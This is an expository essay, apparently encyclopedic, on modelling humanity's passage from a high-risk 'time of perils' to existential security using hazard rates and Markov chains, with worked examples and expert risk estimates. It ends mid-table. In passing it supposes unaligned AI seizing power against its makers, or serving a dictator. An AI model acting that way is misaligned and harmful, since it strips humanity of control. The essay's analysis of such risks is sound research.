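# Modelling the transition from a period of high existential risk to a secure long-run state

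## What the models describe and where the idea came from

Some philosophers and economists model humanity's long-run future as a series of moves between a few states. In these models, humanity is now in a dangerous state, in which civilisation has the means to destroy itself and runs a real risk of doing so every century. If it survives long enough, it may reach a safe state, where the risk is far lower and it could last for thousands of centuries. If it does not survive, it ends in a state from which it never recovers. The modeller assigns a probability to each move, then calculates the chance of reaching safety and how long humanity can expect to last. People with limited money to give use the results to decide whether lowering the risk of catastrophe this century would do vastly more good than, say, relieving poverty.

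### Parfit, Sagan and Ord

The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit made an early version of the underlying claim in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), writing that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher MacAskill (2020) collected Parfit's statements on the subject and found that Parfit asserted the claim in print but never argued for it there.

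The astronomer Carl Sagan named this period the "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that many planets might share a progression from life to intelligence, then to science, and then to inventions powerful enough to alter a world. Some civilisations limit what they do with those inventions and pass through the period safely, while others perish. Sagan thought the period was brief, a few centuries in the Earth's 4.5 billion years, so a visitor arriving at a random moment would have less than a one in ten million chance of landing in it. He also noticed that the technology that first lets a species wipe itself out also first lets it leave its planet.

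Parfit's later versions also mention danger. In *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that if people act wisely over the next few centuries, "humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period", and that their descendants could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill believes this shows Sagan's influence. In a talk at the Oxford Union in 2015, Parfit gave his only known argument for the claim. He said that various things could end human history, the simplest being a very large asteroid, and that settling other planets would protect humanity against many of them, after which the situation would be less critical. This gives a reason to expect more safety later, but he also needed a reason to think the present more dangerous than the past, and asteroids threatened people just as much ten thousand years ago.

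Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, supplied the other half of the idea. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) dates the start of the period to the first atomic bomb, when the threat from humanity's own power overtook the threat from nature. Like Sagan, he attributes the danger to power having grown very fast and wisdom hardly at all. He puts the risk of extinction or unrecoverable collapse during the twentieth century at about one in a hundred and the existential risk this century at about one in six, and he expects the risk to keep rising if power continues to grow faster than wisdom.

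Ord infers from these numbers that the period must be short. Humanity could not survive many centuries at this level of risk, so within a few centuries it either brings the risk down or destroys itself. The inference depends heavily on the estimate. In an interview published as episode #72 of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020), Ord allowed that at a risk of only 1% a century the period might last a very long time. The inference also establishes only that the period will end, possibly in catastrophe. Ord separately believes that humanity will probably come through, because he thinks people can address risks that people cause.

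A *time of perils* is a limited period of high existential risk, followed by much lower risk if humanity survives it. For example, the risk might be 20% a century until the year 2300 and 0.1% a century after that. The later drop is part of the definition because, as MacAskill points out, if the risk stays high indefinitely, humanity cannot expect a very long future, and the case for treating protecting humanity as enormously valuable no longer holds.

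### Catastrophe, security and lock-in

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. For example, a war would count if it left only a small population of subsistence farmers whose descendants never rebuilt an advanced civilisation.

An existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) includes among its examples a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Extinction can also happen without being a catastrophe. The universe will eventually become uninhabitable, so humanity must end some day, and if it ends then, it loses no future it could have had. Extinction also need not involve any loss if *Homo sapiens*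 evolves into a different species that is just as intelligent and sentient.

Permanence is hard to model because people living just after a global dictatorship took power could not be certain that it would last. Greaves observes that, if one defines catastrophe by what actually happens, a dictatorship that soon falls was never an existential catastrophe. There is no such doubt about extinction. The two outcomes also differ in value, because an empty world contains no human welfare, good or bad, while a permanent tyranny might contain a great deal of suffering. A modeller who puts both into a single state called "catastrophe" therefore assumes that the tyranny never falls, and usually that it is worth the same as extinction.

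*Existential security* is a state in which existential risk is low, though not necessarily zero, and stays low for a very long time. Ord's illustration, quoted in the essay *What is existential security*, is a risk of 1% in the first century, 0.9% in the second and 0.81% in the third, with each century's risk a tenth smaller than the last. A civilisation with these risks has a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, however many centuries pass. A civilisation whose risk stayed at 1% per century would last about 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time *Homo sapiens* has already existed.

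*Value lock-in* is an event after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower set than before, and this is very unlikely to change. For example, a single government could take over the world and use AI to enforce its founding creed on every later generation. The technology writers most often have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. MacAskill treats the prospect of lock-in as a second reason, separate from the time of perils, for thinking the present era is pivotal. Locking in bad enough values would itself be an existential catastrophe, while locking in good ones might be how humanity reaches security.

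Lock-in is one route to persistent path-dependence, a broader phenomenon that MacAskill (2025) examines in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have gone otherwise, lasts about as long as civilisation, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. An example would be if the first people to settle other star systems happened to adopt one set of property rules rather than another, and everyone after them inherited those rules.

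### What a constant risk implies

The modelling goes back to a report by Ord (2014), *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, which showed that on a simple and natural model the value of reducing existential risk is large but not overwhelming. The basic quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. At a hazard rate of 20% per century, one in five civilisations that reach the start of a century do not survive to its end.

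If the hazard rate is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *t* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*t*, and the expected number of further centuries is (1 − *r*)/*r*. The table shows the results for three rates. The first, 20%, is the figure the philosopher Thorstad (2023) uses in *High risk, low reward* to represent a pessimistic view. The second is Ord's estimate for this century, and the third is far more optimistic than either.

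| | 20% per century | One in six per century | 1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving 1 century | 80% | 83% | 99% |
| 5 centuries | 33% | 40% | 95% |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 16% | 90% |
| 20 centuries | 1.2% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 100 centuries | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 80 million | 37% |
| Expected further centuries | 4 | 5 | 99 |

If the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten more centuries and practically no chance of surviving a hundred. Anyone who thinks that the risk is now this high, and that a very long future is a realistic possibility, must therefore also think that the risk will fall. It would have to fall soon to help much, because humanity would probably not survive ten centuries at 20%.

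Thomas Sittler, whom later authors cite as Tom Adamczewski, modelled such a fall in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018). The paper starts from Ord's constant-risk case and adds an event that permanently lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 10% a century for ten centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Expected survival is then roughly 350 centuries, compared with nine if the risk had stayed at 10%. Only about a third of civilisations survive until the risk drops, but almost all of the expected 350 centuries come after the drop.

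Whether to expect a drop in risk depends on where the risk comes from, and Sittler contrasts two possibilities. In the first, a few causes, such as great-power war and pandemics, account for most of the danger, so a civilisation that has lasted a thousand centuries has presumably dealt with them. The second uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where some of the balls are fatal. If the urn never runs out, surviving every earlier draw doesn't protect a civilisation from the next one.

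Thorstad developed the model further in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and then in *High risk, low reward*. In the second, he describes a time of perils by its length, the risk during it and the *post-peril risk*, meaning the hazard rate after it ends. A technical report by Muñoz Morán, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, adds more complicated patterns of risk over time and lets the duration of an intervention's effects vary.

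### From a fixed date to a chain of states

In both Sittler's version and Thorstad's, the danger ends on a date that the modeller picks in advance. Nobody knows the real date, and one way to leave it open is to use a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of moving to a given state next depends only on the present state. In such a chain, a civilisation that has been in danger for thirty centuries is as likely to escape in the next century as one that has been in danger for three.

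A *transition probability* is the chance of moving from one state of the model to another in one time step, for example a 10% chance of moving from danger to security in a century. A chain can be written as a table of these probabilities in which every row adds up to 100%. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| State this century | Perils next century | Security next century | Catastrophe next century |
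|---|---|---|---|
| Time of perils | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Existential security | 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 10% in the first row is the *exit rate*, the chance per time step of leaving the time of perils for a stable state. The 20% beside it is the hazard rate during the perils, and the 0.1% in the second row is the post-peril risk. Catastrophe, such as extinction, is an *absorbing state*, which the model never leaves after entering it.

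Each century, 10% of the civilisations in danger reach security and 20% meet with catastrophe. The chance of ever reaching security is therefore 10 in 30, or one third. Doubling the rate of reaching security to 20% raises that chance to one half, even though the risk in each dangerous century is unchanged. If the post-peril risk in the second row were zero, security would be absorbing, like catastrophe, and a third of civilisations would last for ever. At 0.1% per century, none do, and those that reach security spend a thousand centuries there on average before catastrophe.

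The chain is this simple because its transition probabilities depend only on the current state. On Sittler's few-causes picture, a long record of survival is good evidence that the danger has shrunk, but a chain with only these three states cannot represent that evidence.

### What the modeller has to supply

Before a model of this kind yields any answer, someone has to fill in the following:

- the states, including whether a collapsed civilisation that might recover gets a state of its own
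- the hazard rate now
- the chance that the dangerous period ends in something stable, and how quickly
- the post-peril risk
- the setbacks, meaning moves in the wrong direction, such as a slide from security back into danger
- the value of each end state, since a flourishing future, a mediocre one that never improves, and extinction should not all receive the same number

Most of these estimates are judgements. The closest to a measurement is the estimate of natural risk, from sources such as asteroids and volcanoes. Humanity has existed for some 2,000 centuries, and if nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction in each of them, the odds of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord concludes from this record that the natural risk is below about one in 2,000 per century. The same reasoning provides little evidence that the risk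 from nuclear weapons is low, because they have existed for less than a century, and no evidence about technologies that nobody has built yet.

Even well-documented events leave a lot to judgement. Ord puts the chance that the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis would escalate to nuclear war between the superpowers at 10 to 50%. President Kennedy said between one in three and even, while Paul Nitze, who advised him during the crisis, said 10%. Turning any of these estimates into an existential risk requires multiplying it by the chance that such a war would have ended civilisation, which is also a guess.

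Ord accepts that he cannot give precise figures, because the risks are too complex for simple mathematics and have no precedent from which to estimate a frequency. He gives numbers anyway, because a phrase like "a grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. That seems right, and other people can also change a stated number and see what happens. The later parameters are the most uncertain, since nobody has ever observed a civilisation leaving a time of perils or living after one, yet much of the answer depends on them. In Sittler's example, raising the post-peril risk from 0.1% to 1% a century cuts the expected future from roughly 350 centuries to about 40, and no evidence available today could show which risk figure is closer to the truth.

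## Choosing the states and deciding what counts as secure

A modeller has to choose the states before estimating anything, because every later number is either the probability of moving between states or the value of being in one. The simplest useful choice is the two-period model Thorstad uses, in which a perilous period lasts until a fixed date and a safe period follows. If existential risk is 15% per century and the perilous period lasts three centuries, the chance of reaching the safe period is 0.85³, or about 61%.

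This model treats surviving until the date and becoming safe as the same event, so a civilisation cannot remain in danger after that date, spend a thousand years under a dictatorship, or slip back from safety into danger. Including these possibilities would require more states and probabilities of moving between them.

### Rates and competing risks

*Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (Mohammad Ismam Huda, 2023) starts from an existing actuarial model that follows patients between three states: healthy, sick and dead. Patients can fall ill and recover any number of times, but nobody leaves the dead state. Patients can change state at any moment, whereas the chain in the previous section moved once a century.

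If a move can happen at any moment, the modeller needs a rate for it. The *transition intensity* is the chance of making the move during a very short interval, divided by the length of the interval, or μ = lim p(h)/h as h shrinks to zero, where p(h) is the chance of having moved after a time h. Huda converts Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 over a century, into an intensity of 0.000339 per year. This gives a chance of about one in a million over a day and 1 − e^(−0.0339), or 1 in 30, over a century. An intensity can be greater than 1, since it is not a probability. At 2 per year, for example, the move happens after six months on average.

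Intensities are useful because those of separate dangers can be added together, unlike probabilities. If one danger would destroy 10% of civilisations in a century and another would destroy 20%, together they destroy 28%, not 30%, because the 2% that would have fallen to both should be counted only once. Ord's estimates for eleven separate dangers this century add up to 19%, but the chance that at least one of them happens is 17.8%.

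The timing of each danger also matters. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change each a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, treating each as if it were the only danger. For illustration, Huda assumes that the nuclear risk peaks around 2050 and the climate risk doubles every ten years. Nuclear war then has a 0.095% chance of being what ends civilisation, and climate change has a 0.088% chance. The figure for climate change is lower because most of its risk comes late in the century, when another catastrophe may already have happened. Eliminating nuclear war would lower the total risk by only 0.082 percentage points, because some of the civilisations it would have destroyed would later be destroyed by something else.

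Huda also calculates that the expected time until catastrophe is 194 years. About 100 of those years come from the period after the first century, and they depend on Huda's assumption that the climate risk then disappears while the AI risk stays for ever at its year-100 level. If the AI risk disappeared as well, the expected time would be roughly 1,000 years. The post mistakenly lists the AI risk as doubling every five years. The figure of 194 years fits a doubling every ten years, and doubling every five would give about 148.

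The example has eleven absorbing states, one for each danger, but only one state in which humanity is alive, so it has no secure state. Huda suggests adding "elevated" states, such as a world 3°C warmer, which are not catastrophes but make one more likely. The modeller can add a secure state in the same way. All the intensities then go into a table *A*, with the total rate of leaving each state entered as a negative number so that every row adds up to zero. If the intensities are constant, e^(*At*) gives the chances of being in each state after a time *t*, and standard software can calculate it.

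Extra states can also make up for a chain's lack of memory. Patients who have been sick for a long time are more likely to die than patients who have just fallen ill. A single "sick" state misses this difference, but splitting it into "recently sick" and "long sick" partly captures it. Huda doubts that memory matters much for existential risk, but it matters at least because survival is evidence about the level of risk. As a commenter on Huda's post pointed out, Ord's figures include uncertainty about the rates themselves. If the 10% estimate for AI stood for an even chance that the risk is 20% per century or zero, a civilisation that survived the first century would more likely be in the zero-risk world, and its risk in the second century would fall to 8.9%.

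A chain with century-long steps is cruder, but it is easier to follow and probably precise enough when the inputs are guesses.

### Four definitions of the secure state

Some definitions of security describe a civilisation's circumstances, such as how many star systems it occupies, and leave open whether it is safe. Others require its risk to be low, so a secure civilisation is safe by definition and the uncertainty is instead about the rate of exit from the high-risk period.

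**Settlements in two star systems.** Sasha Cooper (2022), in *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, counts humanity as secure once it has self-sustaining colonies in at least two star systems, or is somehow guaranteed to get them. This is the last of seven states in a set of models designed to study recovery from collapse. Apart from simplicity, Cooper gives three reasons for the choice:

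- Few conceivable disasters could kill everyone in two star systems, and people from one could resettle the other.
- A technology that could destroy both, such as a hostile AI, would probably have done so during the hundreds or thousands of years it took to get that far.
- If the universe does contain a serious background threat to interstellar civilisations, far less depends on what people do today, so a modeller comparing their options can concentrate on the case where it doesn't.

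The last of these is a fair reason to ignore such threats when comparing two ways of spending money, but it is not evidence that the threats are absent. A chance of security calculated on this basis is the chance of reaching the stars, and anyone estimating the chance of being safe has to lower that figure.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that settling other stars would not make humanity secure. The essay accepts that it would protect humanity from asteroids, volcanic eruptions and nuclear war, none of which can destroy settlements around other stars. But some dangers might spread from star to star, such as self-replicating machines programmed to kill, or vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable form that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Each new settlement is another place where someone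 might start such a disaster. If 100,000 star systems each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of doing so, the total risk would be almost 10% per century.

The argument depends on such weapons being possible and on no government being able to police every star system. The author puts the chance that vacuum decay could happen at 50%, which is a guess. Even so, the argument shows that having two colonies is not the same as having low risk, so a modeller who uses Cooper's definition still has to estimate the risk afterwards.

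Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a civilisation **technologically mature** when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Such a civilisation is not guaranteed to be safe. Humanity could reach maturity with good prospects and later lose them, which Bostrom calls "subsequent ruination". He considers this unlikely, because a mature civilisation would have few dangerous technologies left to discover and superintelligent advice about the ones it had. He thinks the main remaining danger might be hostile intelligence from outside, such as aliens.

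A civilisation can also be in a bad state from the moment it reaches maturity. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich civilisation of machines that have replaced humanity and are not conscious, so nobody enjoys the wealth. If this could never be corrected, it would be an existential catastrophe, however long the machines lasted. A modeller who uses maturity as the end point therefore needs to include at least two mature states, a good one and a ruined one, and divide the exit rate between them.

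Ord defines existential security as low existential risk, whatever keeps it low. This covers every route to safety, including ones nobody has thought of. In Ord's example the risk falls for ever, but the essay *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk would also be enough if it were low enough. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

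A secure civilisation is safe by definition in this model, so the hard question is how likely humanity is to become one. An observer could count a civilisation's colonies but could hardly confirm that its risk was one in 100 trillion. The definition of "secure" also needs to account for every kind of existential risk. A society that permanently gave up advanced technology might face very little danger of extinction for thousands of years, and a modeller who measured only extinction would call it secure. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Burning just enough fuel to hover would keep it up longer before it crashed, but burning fuel faster could get it into space, where it can coast for a very long time.

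In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate stage, a viatopia, at which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Such a society might have very low catastrophic risk, keep many options open and be good at working out what is worth wanting. In a chain, a viatopia would be a state with exits, mostly to excellent futures but presumably a few to bad ones. Judging that a society is "on track" requires an estimate of how likely those exits are, so the modeller still has to put numbers on them.

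**Protection by aligned AI.** Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, sets out a view that he considers fairly common among people worried about AI, on which the dangerous period ends when someone builds and deploys powerful aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals match those of the people it serves. On this view, aligned AI is by definition no threat to humanity. That may be so, but it does not make humanity secure. Bernard lists several further things that would have to be true:

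- The AI can solve the other existential risks, including any that are more political than technical.
- It can stop misaligned AI that someone else builds later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad intentions ever controls it. An AI that simply does what its developers want would be just as useful to a terrorist group.
- No unknown danger arrives that neither people nor the AI foresaw.

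If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of being true, all five would be true about a third of the time. They are probably not independent, since an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics would also be more likely to catch a rival AI, so the chance of all five being true would be higher with the same 80% figures. But anyone who estimates the chance of building aligned AI and then sets later risk to zero has assumed that all five are true without estimating how likely they are.

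The same mistake is possible with the other definitions. Someone might use a forecast of when humanity will settle another star system to set the exit rate, then give the secure state the tiny risk in Ord's definition. Each number might be reasonable, but they describe different states. I would define the state by something observable and estimate its risk separately, so that other people can dispute each number on its own.

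### Where stagnation and oppression belong

Humanity could also survive without ever becoming secure. Bostrom treats *permanent stagnation*, in which humanity never reaches technological maturity, as a separate class of existential catastrophe. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, level off above today's technology, or repeatedly collapse and recover. He doubts that most of these patterns would last, because the longer they continue, the more likely humanity is to either reach maturity or go extinct. A global regime that blocked new technology might be an exception, because surveillance and mind-altering drugs could make it impossible to overthrow.

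Cooper's model has no separate end state for stagnation or permanent dystopia. Both count as failing to become interstellar, and "extinction" includes any civilisation that has not escaped by the time the Sun dies. This works well for calculating the chance of reaching the stars, but less well for calculating the value of the future, because a civilisation that suffers under a tyranny for 500 million years gets the same label as one that dies out next year. Cooper acknowledges that the model includes long-lasting totalitarian governments only in the average chances of moving between states, and that including them properly could change the results a lot.

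A condition should be a separate state if its transition probabilities, or the value of living in it, differ much from those of the other states. If technology stops advancing but the nuclear arsenals remain, humanity is still in the time of perils, with a lower exit rate, so the model needs no new state. A world dictatorship does need one, because it might prevent wars between great powers and last for centuries, and life under it could be far worse. Carl Shulman, in a comment listed in the online encyclopedia entry *Time of perils*, suggests that AI police could enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. A dictator could presumably use the same police to stay in power, so an oppressive state might be very hard to leave.

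How bad a state is and where it leads are separate inputs, because a bad state can also lie on the way to a good one. A commenter on Cooper's post described a simpler model in which humanity starts in a "lake". It can act, which takes it through a "valley of tears" to a permanent "shelter", or it can carry on as usual, which will probably keep it in the lake but might drop it into a "trench" forever. The valley is worse than the lake, but it always leads to the shelter.

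### A running example

The following chain has four states. All of its numbers are invented for illustration.

| State this century | Perilous next century | Secure next century | Oppressive next century | Extinct next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perilous | 55% | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| Secure | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Oppressive | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Extinct | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The oppressive state is a world order that nobody can escape while it lasts. It has a 20% chance of breaking down each century, so it lasts five centuries on average. When it breaks down, humanity returns to the perilous state. The post-peril risk is zero for now.

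Let *p* be the chance that a civilisation now in the perilous state ends up secure. There is a 25% chance that it is secure next century. There is a 55% chance that it is still in the perilous state, where its chance of ending secure is *p* again. There is also a 5% chance that it is under the oppressive order. Call the chance of ending secure from there *q*. Since the order either breaks down or continues, *q* = 0.2*p* + 0.8*q*, which gives *q* = *p*. The oppressive order always falls eventually, and humanity then faces the same odds as before. So:

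*p* = 0.25 + 0.55*p* + 0.05*p*

0.4*p* = 0.25

*p* = 0.625

The chance of ending secure is 62.5%, and the chance of extinction is 37.5%. This is a ratio of 25 to 15, the same as between the two chances in the first row. The oppressive order delays the outcome but doesn't change these chances, and *p* would still be 62.5% if the order had only a 1% chance of breaking down each century. It would then last a hundred centuries on average, so the delay could matter a great deal to anyone who counts the suffering during that time.

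| | Perilous | Secure | Oppressive | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 century | 55% | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| After 3 centuries | 19% | 47% | 7% | 28% |
| After 10 centuries | 2% | 60% | 3% | 36% |
| Eventually | 0% | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

The two-period model with a 15% risk per century for exactly three centuries gave almost the same answer, 61%. But in that model every survivor is safe after three centuries, while in the chain about a quarter of all civilisations are still in danger or under oppression then.

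The first row of the chain needs some care, because each entry is the chance that that move happens and the others do not. Suppose an expert had instead estimated the chances of extinction, security and oppression separately, ignoring the other two each time, as 15%, 25% and 5%. With constant intensities, as in Huda's method, the row would be 12.8% extinct, 22.6% secure, 4.0% oppressive and 60.6% still perilous. The chance of ending secure would rise only slightly, to about 64%.

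How the end states are modelled matters more. If the secure state had the gradually falling risk in Ord's example, about 90.5% of the civilisations that reached it would never suffer a catastrophe, and the chance of lasting security would be 56.5%. If the secure state stayed perfectly safe but the oppressive order never broke down, oppression would become a third permanent outcome, and the chance of security would be 25 in 45, or 55.6%.

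## Setting the risk during the dangerous period

The running example assumed a 15% chance of human extinction in each perilous century, but that figure was invented. A modeller can replace it with an estimate that combines humanity's survival record, which limits how high the natural risk could plausibly be, with expert judgement about human-made risks.

### The bound on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the time humanity has already lasted to limit how high the natural extinction rate could be. This avoids relying on a list of known hazards, which might leave some out. If natural causes have a constant rate μ per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. At a rate of one in 87,000 per year, a species would have a 10% chance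 of lasting that long, and at one in 14,000 the chance would be about one in a million. They conclude that the true rate is probably below one in 87,000 and almost certainly below one in 14,000. Over a century, these rates give risks of about one in 870 and one in 140.

The probable bound is ten times lower if we count from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago. But several species of *Homo* died out during that time, so the shorter record is the safer guide to a single species' risk of extinction.

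Only survivors can do this calculation, so their record might be long even if the extinction rate were high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this possibility with models in which a species must pass some further step, such as inventing writing or science, before it can study its own past. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bounds on the extinction rate loosen by less than a factor of two, however rare the step is. For example, if extinction typically took 1,000 years and the step took a million, the few species that passed the step would have done so after about 1,000 years, so their records would be much shorter than humanity's.

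The bound fails only if the step takes an almost fixed length of time, because then every species able to ask the question would find the same long record. The paper argues that this is implausible because some communities in Africa made art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing can evidently vary a lot. The bound also fits the fossil record. The highest mammal extinction rate the paper cites is 1.8 per species per million years, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

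This reasoning covers only extinction, and only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. The same formula, applied at the same 10% level to the 81 years since the first atomic bomb, excludes only rates above 2.8% per year, or 94% per century. On the illustrative assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that Kennedy's odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis imply an extinction risk that year more than four times their most cautious bound.

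Disease is only partly a natural risk, because planes can now spread natural pathogens. The bound still helps a little. Anyone who thinks natural disease has more than a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year must also think that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

### Ord's estimates

Ord's one in six covers the hundred years from 2020 and combines the following estimates.

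| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers created by people | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers created by people | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Pandemics of natural origin | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
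| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

The first four rows account for 98% of the sum and have the least evidence behind them. "Other" dangers include dystopias, nanotechnology and hostile aliens, and nobody can study an unforeseen danger. The risks from nuclear war and climate change could each be ten times higher than Ord estimates without changing the total much.

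Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. An error of that size in the AI estimate alone would put the total anywhere from 12% to 36%. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA suspects that even this range is too narrow, since a person might still not know the right order of magnitude after years of research. The AI estimate plainly includes an AI that seizes power against its makers' wishes, but he finds it unclear whether it also includes an AI that faithfully serves a dictator, or a gradual handover of power to machines with inhuman values.

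This ambiguity matters in a chain with separate states for extinction and oppression. Ord's figures include permanent dystopia, so a modeller who enters one in six as the chance of extinction, then adds 5% for oppression, may be counting some dictatorships twice. The estimate also takes into account that Ord expects humanity to respond to these dangers. In *The Precipice*, he puts the risk at about twice as high if humanity carries on as usual. A modeller who lowers the one in six because governments will react is therefore counting that reaction twice.

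In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new risk estimates because none had changed much relative to his rough rounding. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, with mixed changes for pandemics and AI. Part of the fall in climate risk came from lower emissions, and part came from research suggesting that extreme warming had always been less likely than scientists feared. A model should treat these differently, because lower emissions change the hazard rate, while the research changes only estimates of it.

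### The forecasting tournament

A modeller will want to know how far others agree with Ord. The largest attempt to find out is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts, mostly on particular risks, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, some covering the next few years and others the rest of the century. They discussed their reasons for months, and the organisers offered money for persuading others.

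The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports the results. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Neither group's median is close to Ord's estimate of one in six, though his figure also counts catastrophes that leave survivors. The superforecasters and Ord also rank the dangers differently. The superforecasters put extinction from nuclear war at 0.074% and from engineered pathogens at 0.01%, while Ord considers engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

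Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because their forecasts for 2100 could not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

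The expert group was also unusual. About 42% of its members had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The wording of the questions may matter even more than the makeup of the group. When the organisers separately surveyed the public, people asked for odds instead of percentages gave extinction risks about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to the subject or to probabilities.

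By 2025, the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had progressed faster than either group expected. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well were no more or less worried about the long run than people who did badly. The experts' better forecast on the Olympiad is therefore weak evidence for their higher risk estimates. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, so a group's median is still a better input than one participant's opinion.

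For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel of experts in May and June 2026 about catastrophes on the same scale. The median expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes one by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly before 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the chance of a catastrophe from any cause is 15%. The tournament's superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. Because the panel expects more risk from faster progress, this is some reason to think the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts of AI risk were too low.

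Estimates from public figures vary even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance that AI ends in disaster, from 10–20% by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.99% by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton called such numbers wild guesses. They also lack a time frame. Nobody can convert a 20% chance of doom into a rate without knowing whether it means 20% by 2040 or 20% ever.

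*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such forecasts at all. That is a reasonable objection to choosing a policy because a survey produced 10% instead of 5%. But a model of the long-run future still needs a value for the risk, and leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. Since the estimates are unreliable, it is better to run the model over a wide range of them.

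### From a cumulative risk to a rate

Before comparing estimates, a modeller has to express them over the same length of time. A cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over a whole interval. If the risk in each period is *r*, the cumulative risk over *N* periods is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. Conversely, the risk per period is 1 minus the *N*th root of the chance of surviving the whole interval. Ord's estimate of one in six over a century therefore implies a constant annual risk of 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18%. Simply dividing one in six by a hundred gives 0.17%, but this approximation gets worse as the risk rises. A 90% risk per century is equivalent to 2.3% per year, while dividing by a hundred gives only 0.9%.

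Confusing cumulative risk with the risk per century can be a serious error over long periods. Thorstad (2023) points out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that a tiny change in cumulative risk can require an enormous change in the risk per century. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving another billion years, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century.

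The next table converts several estimates, assuming each risk is constant. The 19% estimate is the median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

| Source | Event | Estimate | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 6 over 100 years | 0.18% | 17% |
| 2008 conference | Extinction | 19% by 2100 | 0.23% | 20% |
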